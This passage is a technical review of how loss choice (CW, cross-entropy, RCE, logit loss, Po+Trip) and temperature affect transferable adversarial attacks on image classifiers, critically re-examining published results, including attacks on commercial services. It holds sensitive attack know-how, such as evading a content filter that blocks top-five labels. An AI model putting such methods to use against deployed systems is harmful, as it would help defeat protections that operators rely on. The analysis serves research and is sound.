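The last column supports the geometric reading. CW moved images into classes that the surrogate had already ranked fairly high, and cross-entropy showed the same tendency more weakly. RCE showed no such tendency, given that labels picked at random would have had an average rank of about 500. The pattern was the same with a quarter of the budget, where the average ranks were 5 for CW, 75 for cross-entropy and 477 for RCE.

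The success rates, all close to 100%, show none of these differences.

### One family, joined by temperature

Dividing every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax makes the probabilities more even if T is above 1 and more uneven if it is below 1. The cross-entropy weights become

(1/T) × ( pᵢ⁽ᵀ⁾ − 1 if i is the true class, pᵢ⁽ᵀ⁾ otherwise )

where p⁽ᵀ⁾ stands for the probabilities at temperature T. The ratio between the probabilities of two classes i and k is exp((zᵢ − zₖ)/T). As T grows, this ratio approaches 1 for every pair, so all classes approach a probability of 1/K and the direction approaches that of RCE. As T shrinks towards zero, the ratio between a class and any class below it grows without limit. The strongest rival then receives nearly everything that the true class loses, which is the CW direction. The factor 1/T changes only the size.

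In the three-class example, the unit taken from A is divided as follows:

| Temperature | Share to B | Share to C |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at 0 (CW) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Limit at infinity (RCE) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues prove both limits. In *Fuzziness-tuned*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) prove the high-temperature limit for the sign of the pixel gradient, which is what the update rules use. Their attack makes temperature adjustable, and T = 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy.

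Zhang and colleagues then varied the temperature in experiments and recorded the true class's average rank on the surrogate:

| Attack loss | True class's average rank |
|---|---|
| CW | 55.53 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1/100 | 76.89 |
| T = 1/8 | 346.74 |
| T = 1/4 | 393.98 |
| T = 1/2 | 491.71 |
| T = 1 | 752.90 |
| T = 2 | 947.48 |
| T = 4 | 987.93 |
| T = 8 | 999.60 |
| RCE | 1,000.0 |

Results in the upper half of the temperature range match the derivation's prediction. At T = 8, cross-entropy is already nearly indistinguishable from RCE by this measure.

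The CW entry of 55.53 is inconsistent with the paper's other results. The main comparison of losses on the surrogate gives CW an average rank of 391.40, seven times as high, although the two tables agree exactly for cross-entropy and RCE. Two other tables give 390.00 for CW. Its average rank was also much higher in other settings, at 276.59 with a quarter of the budget and 636.75 with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. The conference version contains the same discrepancy, and the paper does not explain it.

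The table seems to show a smooth approach to CW only if 55.53 is correct. If the value is 391.40 instead, cross-entropy would match CW at T = 1/4 and then fall far below it at T = 1/100. Rounding could cause such a fall. At T = 1/100, a lead of only 1.1 logits for the true class gives its rival a probability of about exp(−110), which is too small for the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient would then be zero, so the attack would leave an image that started with such a lead unchanged and still correctly classified. The paper reports no success rates for the different temperatures, so this explanation is a guess. The low-temperature limit holds mathematically, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

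Targeted attacks also adjust temperature. *Logit Margin Matters* uses it so that cross-entropy keeps widening the gap between the chosen class and the others. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), reports that T = 5 suits ResNet-50 as the surrogate and T = 10 suits DenseNet-121, while a margin-based adjustment works better for VGG-16. Both temperatures are well above 1, on the RCE side of ordinary cross-entropy. The paper describes the need to choose an adjustment for each new surrogate as a drawback.

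### RCE is nearly the logit loss

Writing out RCE in logits simplifies it considerably. Each cross-entropy term contains the same quantity, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which appears once in the first part of RCE and, on average, once in the part subtracted from it. It cancels, leaving

RCE(x, y) = −z_y + (1/K) Σₖ zₖ

RCE therefore equals the mean logit minus the logit of the true class. The logit loss omits the mean logit. If the mean logit does not change when the pixels change, the two losses have identical pixel gradients and produce identical attacks.

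Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks barely change the sum of the logits. On the ImageNet-compatible images, ResNet-50's 1,000 logits summed to 0.01 on average, although the highest logit averaged 16.87 and the sum of absolute values was about 1,830. Across five ImageNet networks, the average sums ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. After attacks with CW, cross-entropy or RCE, the sums were still 0.01 on ResNet-50 and 0.02 on DenseNet-121.

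Zhang and colleagues have no clear explanation. They suspect the cause is training with cross-entropy, whose weights on the logits always add up to zero. To test this, they multiplied the probabilities in the training gradient by 1.1 or 0.9. The sum of the logits fell steadily with 1.1 and rose steadily with 0.9, and training failed to converge.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) provides part of the explanation. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for one feature shifts all of an image's logits equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities and the training loss unchanged. The gradients for these weights therefore sum to zero across classes, so training in very small steps preserves the sum of the weights. If the random starting weights sum to nearly zero across classes,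 each image's logits still sum to nearly zero after training.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also found sums near zero in networks whose starting weights averaged 5. Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would gradually remove such a large initial sum.

In targeted attacks, RCE and the logit loss should also behave alike, and Zhang and colleagues describe their transfer as comparable. The two could differ on a surrogate whose mean logit varies, such as a classifier trained with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. There, an attack with the logit loss could improve its loss by lowering all logits together, which does not change the label and has no effect on RCE.

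### Logits do not move freely

The geometric reading treats the logits as if the attacker could set them directly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can only change pixels, but they argue from the chain rule that the best direction for the logits still gives a nearly optimal direction for the pixels.

That argument has a gap, because a pixel change aimed at one class usually affects others. If the attacker takes a small step along the pixel gradient, the logit of class i changes in proportion to

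Σₖ (∂J/∂zₖ) · (∇ₓzᵢ · ∇ₓzₖ)

The product in the second bracket is large when the same pixel changes raise the logits of both classes, as they might for two breeds of sled dog. The logits follow the weights exactly only in special cases, such as when the pixel gradients of all classes are equally long and at right angles to each other.

Suppose that A and B in the three-class example are such related classes. Let their pixel gradients have length 1 and an angle of 60 degrees between them, and let all three gradients add up to zero, so that the mean logit stays fixed. These numbers are invented. The changes in the logits are then:

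| Attack loss | Weights on A, B, C | Actual changes in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.36, 0.29, 0.07 | −0.32, 0.00, 0.32 |
| CW | −1.00, 1.00, 0.00 | −0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| RCE | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | −1.00, −0.50, 1.50 |

Cross-entropy puts most of its positive weight on B, but B's logit stays the same and C's rises. RCE puts equal weights on B and C, but B's logit falls because B shares features with A. Of the three losses, only CW moves the logits in the direction of its weights.

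The results on ResNet-50 show that such effects are large. If the logits could move freely, CW, cross-entropy and RCE would all turn an image into the class that was originally in second place, because none of them raises any other wrong class faster. The new label's average rank before the attack would then be about 2, but the measured averages were 21, 160 and 571 respectively. Under the same assumption, the attack towards the least likely class would raise that class to first place and leave the true class in second, because it never reverses the order of the classes it lowers. Instead, the true class fell to 491st place on average. The geometric reading correctly predicts which losses favour nearby classes, but not how far the ranks move.

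The sign function adds another distortion, since it moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient. The victim's pixel gradients differ from the surrogate's, so the same perturbation may move the victim's logits in yet another direction.

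## Does the choice of loss affect transfer when any wrong label will do?

An untargeted attacker can measure a wrong class's lead over the true class only on the surrogate. A toy model with invented numbers shows why a narrow lead there is not enough. Suppose that the lead on the victim, in logits, equals the lead on the surrogate plus random noise, and that the noise follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4. The noise represents the disagreement between the two models. The chances of success are then:

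| Lead on the surrogate | Chance of fooling the victim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 16 | over 99.9% |

Any positive lead over the correct label fools the surrogate, so raising the lead from 1 to 8 doesn't change the attack's success rate there, but it increases the success rate on the victim by 38 percentage points. Raising the lead from 8 to 16 adds only 2 more points.

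The toy model predicts that examples with almost no lead will fool 50% of victims, which is too high. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured how often such examples transfer. They trained 101 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and used one as the surrogate and the other 100 as victims. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 images with an attack that moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and stays very close to it. On average, these examples fooled 36% of the victims. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the examples fooled only 8%.

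This is probably because the attack chooses a perturbation for its effect on the surrogate, and part of that effect comes from the surrogate's peculiarities. The victim's lead is therefore lower on average as well as noisier. To match the 8% for digits, the toy model's noise would have to average about −5.6 instead of zero. A lead of 1 would then succeed about one time in eight, and a lead of 8 nearly three times in four.

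Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers can't predict whether a particular example will transfer, and that transfer attacks threaten real systems much less than people believe. But they tested only examples near the decision boundary, so their results give little evidence about attacks that push examples further past it. They also found that the original image affected transfer more than the perturbation did. For digits, the transfer rates of examples made from the same image had an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all examples.

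### Gradients that two models share

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, relate transfer to the size of the victim's input gradient, how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with the victim's, and how much the surrogate's loss surface varies.

A short calculation shows why size and alignment matter. Let gₛ and gᵥ be the gradients of the attack loss on the surrogate and the victim, with an angle θ between them. If the attacker moves the image a small Euclidean distance ε along gₛ, the victim's loss rises by about

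ε · ‖gᵥ‖ · cos θ

An attacker with access to the victim would move along gᵥ instead and raise the loss by ε · ‖gᵥ‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. A cosine of 0.2 is far better than chance, since two random directions in an image of 299 by 299 pixels typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.002.

The calculation treats the loss as linear, which is realistic only for small steps. Over longer distances, an attack on a bumpy loss surface can stop at a peak that exists only on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues find that simpler models typically have less variable loss surfaces and make better surrogates. Their experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

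In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) studied deeper networks on CIFAR-10. They saved each surrogate after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and measured how well attacks made on each saved version transferred. For every pair of surrogate and victim, attacks tended to work better when the two models had more similar gradients on clean images. In many pairs, however, the gradients stayed similar late in training while transfer got worse. The surrogates' loss surfaces were more sharply curved at the end of training than at the epoch when their attacks transferred best. A regression on gradient similarity, curvature and the surrogate's architecture accounted for 68% of the variation in the victims' accuracy under attack.

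Attacks transferred much better when the surrogate's training was stopped early. In an I-FGSM attack from ResNet-18 to GoogLeNet, the victim classified 35.4% of the images correctly when the surrogate was fully trained, but only 5.6% when its training was stopped early. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, and one of the five surrogates, MobileNetV2, showed almost none.

The attack loss can affect alignment too. CW pushes the input toward the wrong class that the surrogate scores highest, so if the victim scores a different wrong class highest, part of that push is misdirected. RCE doesn't depend on how the surrogate ranks the wrong classes, and cross-entropy depends on the ranking less than CW does. On this reasoning, RCE should transfer best and CW worst.

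### The confidence parameter κ

The κ in the CW loss is the lead at which the attack stops pushing. In the untargeted version, the attacker maximises

min( maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y , κ )

In the toy model, κ = 8 would be enough for a success rate of 98%.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, credit Carlini and Wagner with the idea that high-confidence examples transfer better. They also cite a later comparison of 18 classifiers by Su and colleagues, who found that a larger κ helped untargeted attacks slightly. Mao and colleagues tested the idea on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They used 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on 200 images for each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification. For object recognition, they trained the surrogates to distinguish ten ImageNet classes.

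Only Baidu's service was clearly more vulnerable to examples with a larger logit lead on the surrogate. Mao and colleagues also ran the CW attack against Amazon's and Baidu's services with different values of κ, which sets the required lead, and a larger κ did not always help. With one surrogate, raising κ from 60 to 200 did not improve results on Amazon's service. It also yielded about a quarter fewer adversarial examples, because the attack more often ran out of steps before reaching the required lead.

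When they measured the lead in probabilities instead of logits, the success rate rose almost linearly with it. They attribute the difference to scale. Rescaling a model's logits changes every lead without changing the predicted labels, so a lead of 20 logits may be large on one surrogate and small on another. The toy model has the same limitation, since a lead of 8 is safe only if the two models disagree by about 4.

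Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. If only two classes compete, leads of 1, 2, 4 and 8 logits give probability gaps of 0.46, 0.76, 0.96 and 0.999, while leads of 60 and 200 logits both give a gap of almost exactly 1. So the probability gap grows where the toy model predicts large gains and levels off where it predicts almost none. An attacker who raises κ from 60 to 200 may be far past the useful range.

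Perturbation size also confounds the correlation with confidence. Mao and colleagues pooled examples from nine attacks, some of which stop once the wrong label has a small lead, to keep the perturbation small. Examples from those attacks may transfer badly because of the low confidence, the small perturbation or both.

### The smallest perturbation or the whole budget

κ matters most for attacks that seek the smallest perturbation. With κ = 0, such an attack aims for an image just across the surrogate's decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues contrast this with maximum-confidence attacks, which use the whole budget to push the image as far as possible into the wrong region. They study only maximum-confidence attacks because, they write, researchers widely accept that high-confidence examples transfer better.

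FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are also designed to use the budget. With the uncapped CW loss, I-FGSM keeps increasing the wrong label's lead over the correct one after the surrogate misclassifies the input, whereas with the capped version and κ = 0 it would stop there. Two attacks both called "I-FGSM with the CW loss" could therefore transfer very differently.

The attacks that minimise the perturbation did worst on the commercial services. In the object-recognition task, FGSM's success rate was about 7 points higher than that of PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, and PGD's was about 5 points higher than that of the CW attack with κ = 0. DeepFool, which also minimises the perturbation, did about as badly as CW.

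Mao and colleagues found that success had a correlation above 0.8 with the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any single pixel value. To test whether length itself helps, they moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, and repeated this up to 1,000 times until the surrogate made an error. These perturbations used no gradient, but they caused errors on 39.1% of images on Google's service, 36.7% on Baidu's, 25.4% on Alibaba's and 16.5% on Amazon's. Many gradient-based attacks with the same limit per pixel did worse. Some of what experiments count as transfer may therefore be ordinary damage from strong noise, and the attack loss affects that part only through the perturbation's length.

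### Overfitting or too few steps?

The momentum paper and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues both found that I-FGSM fools the surrogate more often than FGSM but often transfers worse. Zhang and colleagues quote an early suggestion by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio that the better a method is at fooling the network, the worse it might transfer. If that were a general rule, a loss that attacked the surrogate more effectively would tend to harm transfer.

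Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual settings explain at least part of this pattern. These are ten steps of 1.6 levels each and a budget of 16, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. A value that moves up seven times and down three ends only 6.4 levels from where it started. FGSM moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the full 16 levels, so its perturbation is usually larger.

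Increasing either the step size or the number of steps, each varied separately, improved transfer, and with enough steps I-FGSM overtook FGSM. More steps also helped when MI, DI or TI was added, until the success rate levelled off.

Their results can be set roughly beside those of Wang and colleagues, who also used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the ImageNet-compatible images and a budget of 16. The table gives success rates in percent with cross-entropy:

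| Source | Attack | Steps | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | FGSM | 1 step of 16 levels | 54.6 | 32.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | I-FGSM | 10 steps of 1.6 levels | 36.5 | 17.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | I-FGSM | 20 steps of 4 levels | 76.4 | 34.8 |

The last attack could move a pixel value by 80 levels in total, five times the budget, so the value could change direction several times and still reach the limit. On both victims, its success rate was about twice that of the ten-step attack. The comparison isn't exact because the two VGG-16 networks differ (one uses batch normalisation) and other details may differ.

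FGSM already moves almost every pixel value to its limit, so I-FGSM cannot make a meaningfully longer perturbation within the same budget. If I-FGSM transfers better, length can't be the whole explanation, and its perturbations must point in better directions.

Mao and colleagues found that FGSM beat PGD on commercial services, which seems to contradict this. However, they warn that their conclusions about attacks apply only to the settings they chose, which they did not optimize. PGD might still overtake FGSM with more or larger steps.

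Overfitting to the surrogate still seems to occur. Miller and Vosoughi found that momentum improved transfer most on surrogates with sharply curved loss surfaces, where an attack is more likely to get stuck at a local peak. With a fully trained ResNet-18 surrogate, I-FGSM reduced another ResNet-18's accuracy to 22.4%, and MI-FGSM reduced it to 15.6%. With an undertrained surrogate, both attacks reduced it to about 2.2%. Both attacks took enough steps to cover twice the budget, so too few steps are unlikely to explain the gap on the fully trained surrogate.

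### CW, cross-entropy and RCE compared

Zhang and colleagues compared the three losses using 20 steps of 4 levels and a budget of 16. The table gives the results for I-FGSM attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to five victims. Each cell contains the success rate in percent, followed by the true class's average rank on the victim, out of 1,000 (the interest class rank, or ICR).

| Victim | CW | Cross-entropy | RCE |
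|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 76.5 / 14.8 | 75.4 / 34.2 | 75.8 / 72.1 |
| VGG-16 | 74.3 / 18.6 | 76.4 / 40.9 | 78.5 / 80.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.6 / 24.2 | 85.2 / 61.2 | 85.6 / 144.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.2 / 22.7 | 77.3 / 39.2 | 79.8 / 70.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.6 / 5.5 | 34.8 / 7.5 | 36.8 / 13.4 |

On DenseNet-121, the success rates differ by at most 1.1 points, or 11 of the 1,000 images. A success rate near 76% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so the difference is too small to tell which loss is better there. The rank of the true class differs far more. RCE pushed it about twice as far down as cross-entropy did and almost five times as far as CW did.

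Four of these victims are fairly easy to fool from ResNet-50. Inception-v3 is harder, which leaves more room for a better loss to show an advantage. These are the success rates on Inception-v3 for both surrogates in the paper, with plain I-FGSM and with MI, DI and TI added:

| Surrogate and attack | CW | Cross-entropy | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, I-FGSM | 34.6 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| ResNet-50, with MI, DI and TI | 76.8 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
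| DenseNet-121, I-FGSM | 42.3 | 45.7 | 44.1 |
| DenseNet-121, with MI, DI and TI | 76.9 | 84.3 | 82.8 |

With MI, DI and TI, CW's success rate was 5.6 points lower than cross-entropy's when ResNet-50 was the source model and 7.4 points lower when it was DenseNet-121. Both gaps are too large to attribute to the sample of images. Cross-entropy and RCE were within 2 points of each other in all four rows, and each was higher in two. Adding MI, DI and TI made a much larger difference than changing the loss. For cross-entropy with ResNet-50 as the source, it raised the success rate from 34.8% to 82.4%.

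The paper's ImageNet tests compare the losses in 20 settings, with two surrogates, two versions of the attack and five victims for each combination. Cross-entropy beat CW in 18 of them, and its average advantage over all 20 was 2.2 points. RCE beat cross-entropy in 11, lost in 8 and tied in 1, with an average advantage of only 0.3 points. When I-FGSM used DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, RCE did worse than cross-entropy on four of the five victims but 3.7 points better on the fifth, MobileNetV2. The comparisons share images and models, so they are not independent.

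These results support only half of the prediction from gradient alignment. CW, which depends most on which wrong class the surrogate ranks highest, usually transferred worst. But RCE, which does not depend on how the surrogate ranks the wrong classes, was hardly better than cross-entropy. CW also matches the attack goal on the surrogate most closely, because its sign shows exactly whether the surrogate errs, but this closer match did not improve transfer in these tests.

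The order changed with the dataset. Zhang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The success rates were:

| Dataset and victim | CW | Cross-entropy | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
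| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 93.6 | 96.0 | 96.3 |

RCE had the lowest success rate on every CIFAR-10 victim and the highest on every CIFAR-100 victim. The paper says that the CIFAR results follow the same trend as the ImageNet results. The ranks do, since RCE raised them in every case, but the success rates on CIFAR-10 do not.

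The number of classes may explain the reversal. The surrogate and victim are more likely to have the same highest-scoring wrong class when there are ten classes than when there are a hundred, so concentrating on that class reduces CW's transfer less on CIFAR-10. This is a guess, and nearly all the CIFAR-10 differences are under one point.

### Does the true class's rank matter?

Zhang and colleagues describe RCE as much stronger than cross-entropy, mainly because of its ICR, which combines a series of stricter tests into one number. An attack succeeds at level k if the true class is no longer among the victim's top k classes, so the ordinary success rate is the case k = 1. If the true class falls to 20th place, for example, the attack succeeds at k = 10 but not at k = 30.

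A high average rank for the true class can hide failed attacks. In the attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the true class stayed in first place for roughly a quarter of the images with every loss. Among the images that did fool the victim, the true class's average rank was about 19 with CW, 45 with cross-entropy and 95 with RCE. A few very large ranks can also raise an average, but they can't explain all of RCE's advantage, since RCE also had higher success rates over a wide range of k.

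Zhang and colleagues recommend ICR because ordinary success rates are now too high to distinguish good attacks from better ones. With MI, DI and TI, attacks from ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on more than 99% of the images using either cross-entropy or RCE, but the true class's average rank, which ICR measures, was 221 with cross-entropy and 483 with RCE. The best possible rank for an attack is 1,000, so attacks still have plenty of room to improve on ICR.

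Choosing a harder victim also avoids the ceiling while keeping the original goal. Against Inception-v3, the same attack produced an average rank of 142 with RCE and 90 with cross-entropy, but RCE raised the success rate by only 0.6 points. With DenseNet-121 as the source, RCE raised the average rank from 99 to 145, while the success rate fell by 1.5 points. A ceiling can't explain these results, because about one image in six still did not fool the victim.

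Rank and success can diverge because rank counts how many wrong classes lead the true class, while the attacker needs only one. Suppose one perturbation leaves a single wrong class ahead of the true class by 2 logits on the victim, so the true class ranks 2nd, and another leaves 70 wrong classes ahead by at most 0.3, so it ranks 71st. Both attacks succeed, but the second is closer to failing because a small rise in the true class's logit would restore the correct label. The size of the lead on the victim therefore matters more to this attacker than the number of classes ahead.

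The true label's rank can matter directly when a system uses more than its top label. For example, an image filter might block a picture if a banned class is among the five most likely labels, so an attacker would need to push that class to sixth place or lower. Mao and colleagues tested commercial services that return several labels with confidence scores. They counted an untargeted attack as a success only if no label matching the original class stayed above a threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. Under this rule, moving the true label out of first place might not be enough, and lowering its rank helps only if its score falls as well.

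Ranking the true class low might also help the attack survive later changes to the image. Zhang and colleagues doubled the brightness of their adversarial images, doubled the contrast or added random noise, then classified the results with the surrogate, ResNet-50. Noise had the largest effect, moving the true class's average rank from 390 to 33 with CW, from 753 to 71 with cross-entropy and from 1,000 to 201 with RCE. RCE kept the true class furthest from first place, but the results are only average ranks, which don't show how often the noise restored the correct label.

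## Why does cross-entropy stall when one particular label is wanted?

In untargeted attacks, replacing cross-entropy changed success rates by only a few points. In targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular label, the difference is much larger and grows with the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on ResNet-50 with MI, DI and TI and applied them to DenseNet-121. After 20 steps, cross-entropy had a success rate of 26.9% and the logit loss 29.3%. After 100 steps the rates were 39.4% and 63.3%, and after 300 steps 42.6% and 72.5%. Since the two losses perform similarly at 20 steps, an explanation has to account for what goes wrong with cross-entropy later in the attack.

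### The vanishing gradient

The usual explanation comes from *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020). In a targeted attack, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is pₜ − 1, where pₜ is the surrogate's probability for the chosen label t. This gradient is close to −1 when pₜ is near 0, but only −0.01 once pₜ reaches 0.99. The gradients for the other classes' logits add up to 1 − pₜ, so they shrink too.

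The logit loss keeps a weight of −1 at every step. Zhao and colleagues argue that pₜ quickly approaches 1 under cross-entropy, so the gradient vanishes and further steps achieve little, while the logit loss can keep improving. When they tracked both losses on 100 random images, cross-entropy soon fell almost to zero, but the logit loss kept falling and its gradients stayed relatively large.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, derive the same result from the surrogate's last layer. With φ for the features that enter this layer and wᵢ for the weights of class i,

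∇ₓJ = [ (pₜ − 1) wₜ + Σᵢ≠ₜ pᵢ wᵢ ] · ∂φ/∂x

The bracket shrinks towards zero as the surrogate becomes confident, and the gradient on the pixels shrinks with it.

Li and colleagues add that, in an attack with momentum, early gradients dominate the running total if later ones are small. The attack then keeps moving in nearly the same direction, which they call "noise curing". In their view, a fixed direction helps an untargeted attack, which only has to move away from the true class, but a targeted attack needs to adapt its direction to find a minimum for one class.

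### What remains of the argument under sign steps

Neither I-FGSM nor MI-FGSM depends on the size of the gradient. Suppose that the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.99 and two rivals 0.008 and 0.002. The gradient of cross-entropy on the three logits is then

(−0.01, 0.008, 0.002) = 0.01 × (−1, 0.8, 0.2)

The factor 0.01 therefore changes no step of either attack. This follows directly from the update rules and was not measured.

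The cross-entropy gradient does differ in direction from the logit loss gradient, which is (−1, 0, 0). Cross-entropy raises the target's logit and also lowers its rivals' logits, with 80% of the downward push on the class the surrogate ranks second. Early in the attack, the strongest rival is usually the true class, which the victim also ranks first. Later, it is the surrogate's second-ranked class, which may not be the victim's.

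The runner-up late in the attack may also resemble the target. Suppose the two are different breeds of sled dog, and their pixel gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 (invented numbers). A small step of length 1 (in arbitrary units) along the target's gradient raises the target's logit by 1.00 and the runner-up's by 0.80. A step of the same length that pushes the target up and the runner-up down with equal weight raises the target's logit by only 0.32 and lowers the runner-up's by 0.32. The second step widens the gap between the two breeds faster, but it cancels most of what they have in common. It relies on the features that separate them on this surrogate, which may transfer less well than the features of sled dogs in general.

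Li and colleagues acknowledge that MI-FGSM rescales its gradients, but object that this gives every step the same influence, however weak its gradient. They also report that successive perturbations are still very similar in the last few steps. This similarity is weak evidence of a problem with cross-entropy, because momentum produces it by itself. With μ = 1, even if the gradients of 20 steps were equally long and mutually orthogonal, the running totals after 19 and 20 steps would have a cosine similarity of √(19/20), or about 0.97.

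The measurement also covers only ten images and 20 steps. The plot's scale for the target's average probability ends at 0.70, which implies that 1 − pₜ still averaged at least 0.30. The gradient on the logits had therefore shrunk but was still far from zero.

### Where the size still matters

Momentum without normalisation is one exception. Suppose ten early gradients each add 1 to a pixel's running total, and later gradients are −0.01 each. With μ = 1, the attack needs 1,000 steps to cancel the total, but only about ten if it normalises the gradients to equal size. The algorithm that Li and colleagues print for their own attack omits the normalisation, so noise curing could be a real problem for cross-entropy in that version.

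Rounding can also change the gradient's direction as well as its size. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the target leads its only serious rival by about 17 logits, the computer rounds pₜ to exactly 1 and the target's weight, pₜ − 1, to exactly 0, but it can still represent the rival's weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The computed gradient then lowers the rival's logit but no longer raises the target's.

Gradient size also matters when an attacker adds up losses from several surrogates or several altered copies of the image. If one surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.99 and another 0.50, their cross-entropy gradients carry factors of 0.01 and 0.50, so the second surrogate has far more influence on the step. This may be useful, because the attack concentrates on the surrogate that gives the target a lower probability. With the logit loss, both factors are 1. The uneven weighting also disappears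 if the attacker averages the surrogates' logits before applying softmax, as Li and colleagues do, because a single set of probabilities then applies to all of them.

### A margin that stops growing

*Logit Margin Matters* explains the stall differently, arguing that cross-entropy stops widening the target's logit margin over other classes. The paper reports attacks on ResNet-50 using 50 random images and 300 steps with each loss. It plots the three highest logits, including the target's, and the target's average margin over the 20 strongest other classes.

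With cross-entropy, the target's logit and those of its strongest rivals all rose rapidly in the first few steps. The margin between the target and its rivals then levelled off, at around 10 logits in the paper's example, and stayed there as the logits fell together. With the logit loss, the target's logit and the margin kept growing for all 300 steps. The plot's scale runs to 175 for the logit loss and 30 for cross-entropy. The rivals' logits also rose considerably with the logit loss, as they do in the sled-dog example.

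The paper's reason for the levelling-off is close to the vanishing-gradient argument. It rewrites the gradient on the features as a sum over the rivals:

−Σᵢ≠ₜ pᵢ (wₜ − wᵢ)

All the terms approach zero as the rivals' probabilities do. With a single rival, pₜ is already above 0.997 at a margin of 6.

The proposed remedy is a temperature T above 1. If cross-entropy stops making progress at a margin of v without it, it should stop at T · v with it. The plots agree with this insofar as the margin kept growing at T = 5 and T = 20, and the T = 20 curves closely resembled those for the logit loss.

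But sign steps weaken this derivation too. All the terms can shrink without changing the direction of their sum, and the attack still moves pixels by a fixed amount. The logits kept falling after the margin levelled off, so the attack had not stopped. This leaves open why the later steps no longer widened the margin. One possibility is that a new runner-up emerges whenever the attack pushes the old one down, so successive steps partly undo each other. The pixel budget may also leave little room for improvement in the directions that cross-entropy favours. The paper tests neither explanation.

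### A gradient that grows

Li and colleagues designed a loss to counter the shrinking gradient. It uses the Poincaré distance, a measure defined inside a ball of radius 1, in which distances grow without limit towards the edge:

d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The target point v has an entry just below 1 for the target class and 0 for the others, so it lies almost at the edge. The gradient is meant to grow as u approaches v. In the paper's test on ten images, it grew slightly over 20 steps, while the cross-entropy gradient shrank.

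They combine this distance with a triplet term, which penalises outputs that are not sufficiently closer to the target than to the true class:

[ D(z, t) − D(z, y) + γ ]₊

D is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine between the logits and a label's vector, and the bracket counts as zero when it is negative. The full loss, Po+Trip, adds 0.01 times this triplet term to the Poincaré distance. The triplet term is meant to address perturbations that raise the target's logit but still leave the image close to the true class.

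*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) describes cross-entropy as having a vanishing gradient and Po+Trip as having an amplified one. It reports that applying one transformation to the logits before computing the loss reduces both problems and improves transfer. However, transforming the logits can change the gradient's direction as well as its size, so the improvement does not show whether size or direction was the problem.

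Zhao and colleagues also argue that the growing gradient makes the steps too large, so that the attack overshoots the minimum. But under their sign-based update rule, every step moves a pixel value by the same 2 levels. In their own tests, changing the step size had little effect on any of the three losses, though larger steps helped slightly.

The geometry may matter less than its designers intended. On clean images, the absolute values of ResNet-50's 1,000 logits add up to about 1,830. If this total stays roughly the same during the attack, a highest logit of 25 becomes an entry of only 0.014 in u. The squared length of u cannot exceed its largest absolute entry, so u stays close to the centre of the ball, far from the edge where distances grow rapidly. On this estimate, the growth that Li and colleagues measured on other networks probably has another cause.

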